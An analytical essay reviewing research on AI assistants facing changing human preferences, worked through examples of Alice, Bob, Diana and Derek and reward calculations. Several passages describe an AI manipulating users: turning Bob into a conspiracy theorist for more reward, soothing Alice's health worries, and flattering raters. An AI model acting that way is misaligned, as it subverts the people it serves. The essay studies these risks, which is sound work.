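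In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Suppose that when Alice is hungry, she values fast food at 6 and salad at −1, and when she is not hungry, she values fast food at −5 and salad at 3. We can interpret these numbers in at least three ways.

**One reward that depends on hunger.** Fast food is better for Alice when she is hungry. If she had foreseen this perfectly, she would not have asked the assistant to refuse to order it, because a perfect planner with one fixed reward never gains by giving up options. But people tend to underestimate how much hunger will change their tastes. If Alice foresees only half of the change, she predicts that on a hungry evening fast food will be worth $0.5\times6+0.5\times(-5)=0.5$ and salad $0.5\times(-1)+0.5\times3=1$,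 so she wrongly expects salad to be better. Her first request was a mistake, and the assistant should order the fast food.

**One stable aim and a lapse.** On this account, −5 and 3 represent Alice's considered judgment of what she should eat on any evening, and hunger makes her act against it. She expected this, like the man who stays out of the bar, so the assistant should refuse.

If Alice switches between two reward functions, she has different values when she is hungry. Neither set of values automatically has authority over the other, so it is unclear which should count.

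All three interpretations fit both of Alice's requests. Carroll and colleagues add the complication that an assistant rewarded in training for her future satisfaction may learn to soothe her worries about her health, so that she eats badly and is content. By the end she approves of this, though it would have horrified her at the start.

### Bob, Diana and the limits of a formula

In a second example of the conflict, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he values seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI leaves him alone, he returns to his original state. The table gives the total value over three steps.

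| Whose judgment counts | Show them every time | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that we still have to choose a row if we put Bob's preferences in the state and give the AI a single reward function. If the reward at each step follows Bob's preferences at that step, we have chosen the first row, and the AI gets more reward by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Over 100 steps, it would get 9,800 by doing so and only 1,000 by leaving him alone. If the single reward function is something else, we still have to say what it is. Their theorem shows that a fixed reward can reproduce any rule for scoring Bob's whole history, but someone has to choose the rule.

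Judging everything by a person's original preferences also has problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet, and will keep pushing after he comes to hate it.

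Carroll and colleagues say these choices already matter in existing systems. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come close to the first row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbots trained on human ratings come closer to the last row, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

Carroll and colleagues argue against expecting any rule to give the right answer in every case. They compare Bob with Diana, whose AI trainer had to decide whether to nudge her off the couch. Her numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, but a rule that uses only the numbers and transition probabilities must give the same answer for both.

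One reply is that the two cases do not call for opposite answers. Perhaps Diana is entitled to her evening on the couch, and Carroll and colleagues agree that nudging her could be paternalistic. Another is that the numbers leave out relevant facts that a better model would include. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on incomplete descriptions, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant facts in practice.

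The second reply is stronger than Carroll and colleagues suggest, at least for Bob. If he wants to know the truth throughout and the AI has misled him, his new preference is a derived one that rests on false beliefs. We could then judge the AI's actions by what Bob would want if his beliefs were correct, a rule they mention as a way to discourage deception. This rule does not help with Diana, who has no false beliefs about exercise. It also requires someone to decide which of Bob's beliefs are false.

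The AI cannot tell from Bob's behavior whether it has changed his values or overridden them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can describe a manipulated person either as still rational with a new reward, or as having the old reward but no longer acting on it. Both descriptions predict the same clicks. Armstrong and Mindermann also show why even a little uncertainty about which description is right is dangerous. Suppose the best outcome by Bob's original goals has a value of 10. The AI could instead give him an easy goal, with a value of 100 by the new goal and 9.5 by his original goals. If the AI assigns only a 1 percent probability to the new goal being what he really wants, manipulating him has an expected value of $0.01\times100+0.99\times9.5\approx10.4$, which is more than 10.

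### The case for stable aims

It would also be a mistake for an assistant to treat every shift in behavior as a possible change in values, alarming as Bob's case is, since most shifts are more ordinary. Methods that infer rewards from behavior already tend to confuse values with passing states and lack of skill. Carroll and colleagues note that such a method can infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who gives in and eats a donut wanted it all along.

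Suppose Alice has one stable aim, to protect her health, but gives in to hunger on two evenings a month. A switching-reward model would find a "healthy" mode and a "fast food" mode, and would predict her orders well. An assistant that served whichever mode was active would respect her aim on the 28 evenings when she needed no help. It would abandon her aim on the two evenings she had asked for help with, because it would treat her hunger as a new set of values and see no reason to help her resist it.

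Carroll and colleagues agree that hunger, satiation and changed beliefs should generally not count as changes of reward, but they add that separating these factors from values is hard and itself involves value judgments. To find out what a person really wants, an analyst would have to correct for every bias in the person's choices, or consult the person in an ideal state, fully informed and calm. Carroll and colleagues doubt that either is possible, or that a single true reward function necessarily exists.

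The opposite error is to treat a change of conviction as a lapse. Alice may have thought carefully and decided that she no longer wants to organize her life around her health. An assistant that kept refusing would then be holding her to values she had given up. It could ask her when she is not hungry, which would help to distinguish a conviction from a lapse but would also favor what she wants when she is not hungry. Her answer might also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values.

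An assistant can sometimes help without deciding which interpretation is right. Carroll and colleagues propose a test called *unambiguous desirability*. A policy passes if its value is at least as high as that of doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. If doing nothing has a value of 0 for Alice, fast food fails because of the −5 and salad fails because of the −1. But a homemade pizza with a value of 4 when she is hungry and 1 when she is not would pass, so the assistant could suggest it whichever interpretation of her requests is correct. For Bob, only doing nothing passes, which seems right. Only doing nothing passes for Diana too, so her trainer would never nudge her, even if she would have been glad of it every time.
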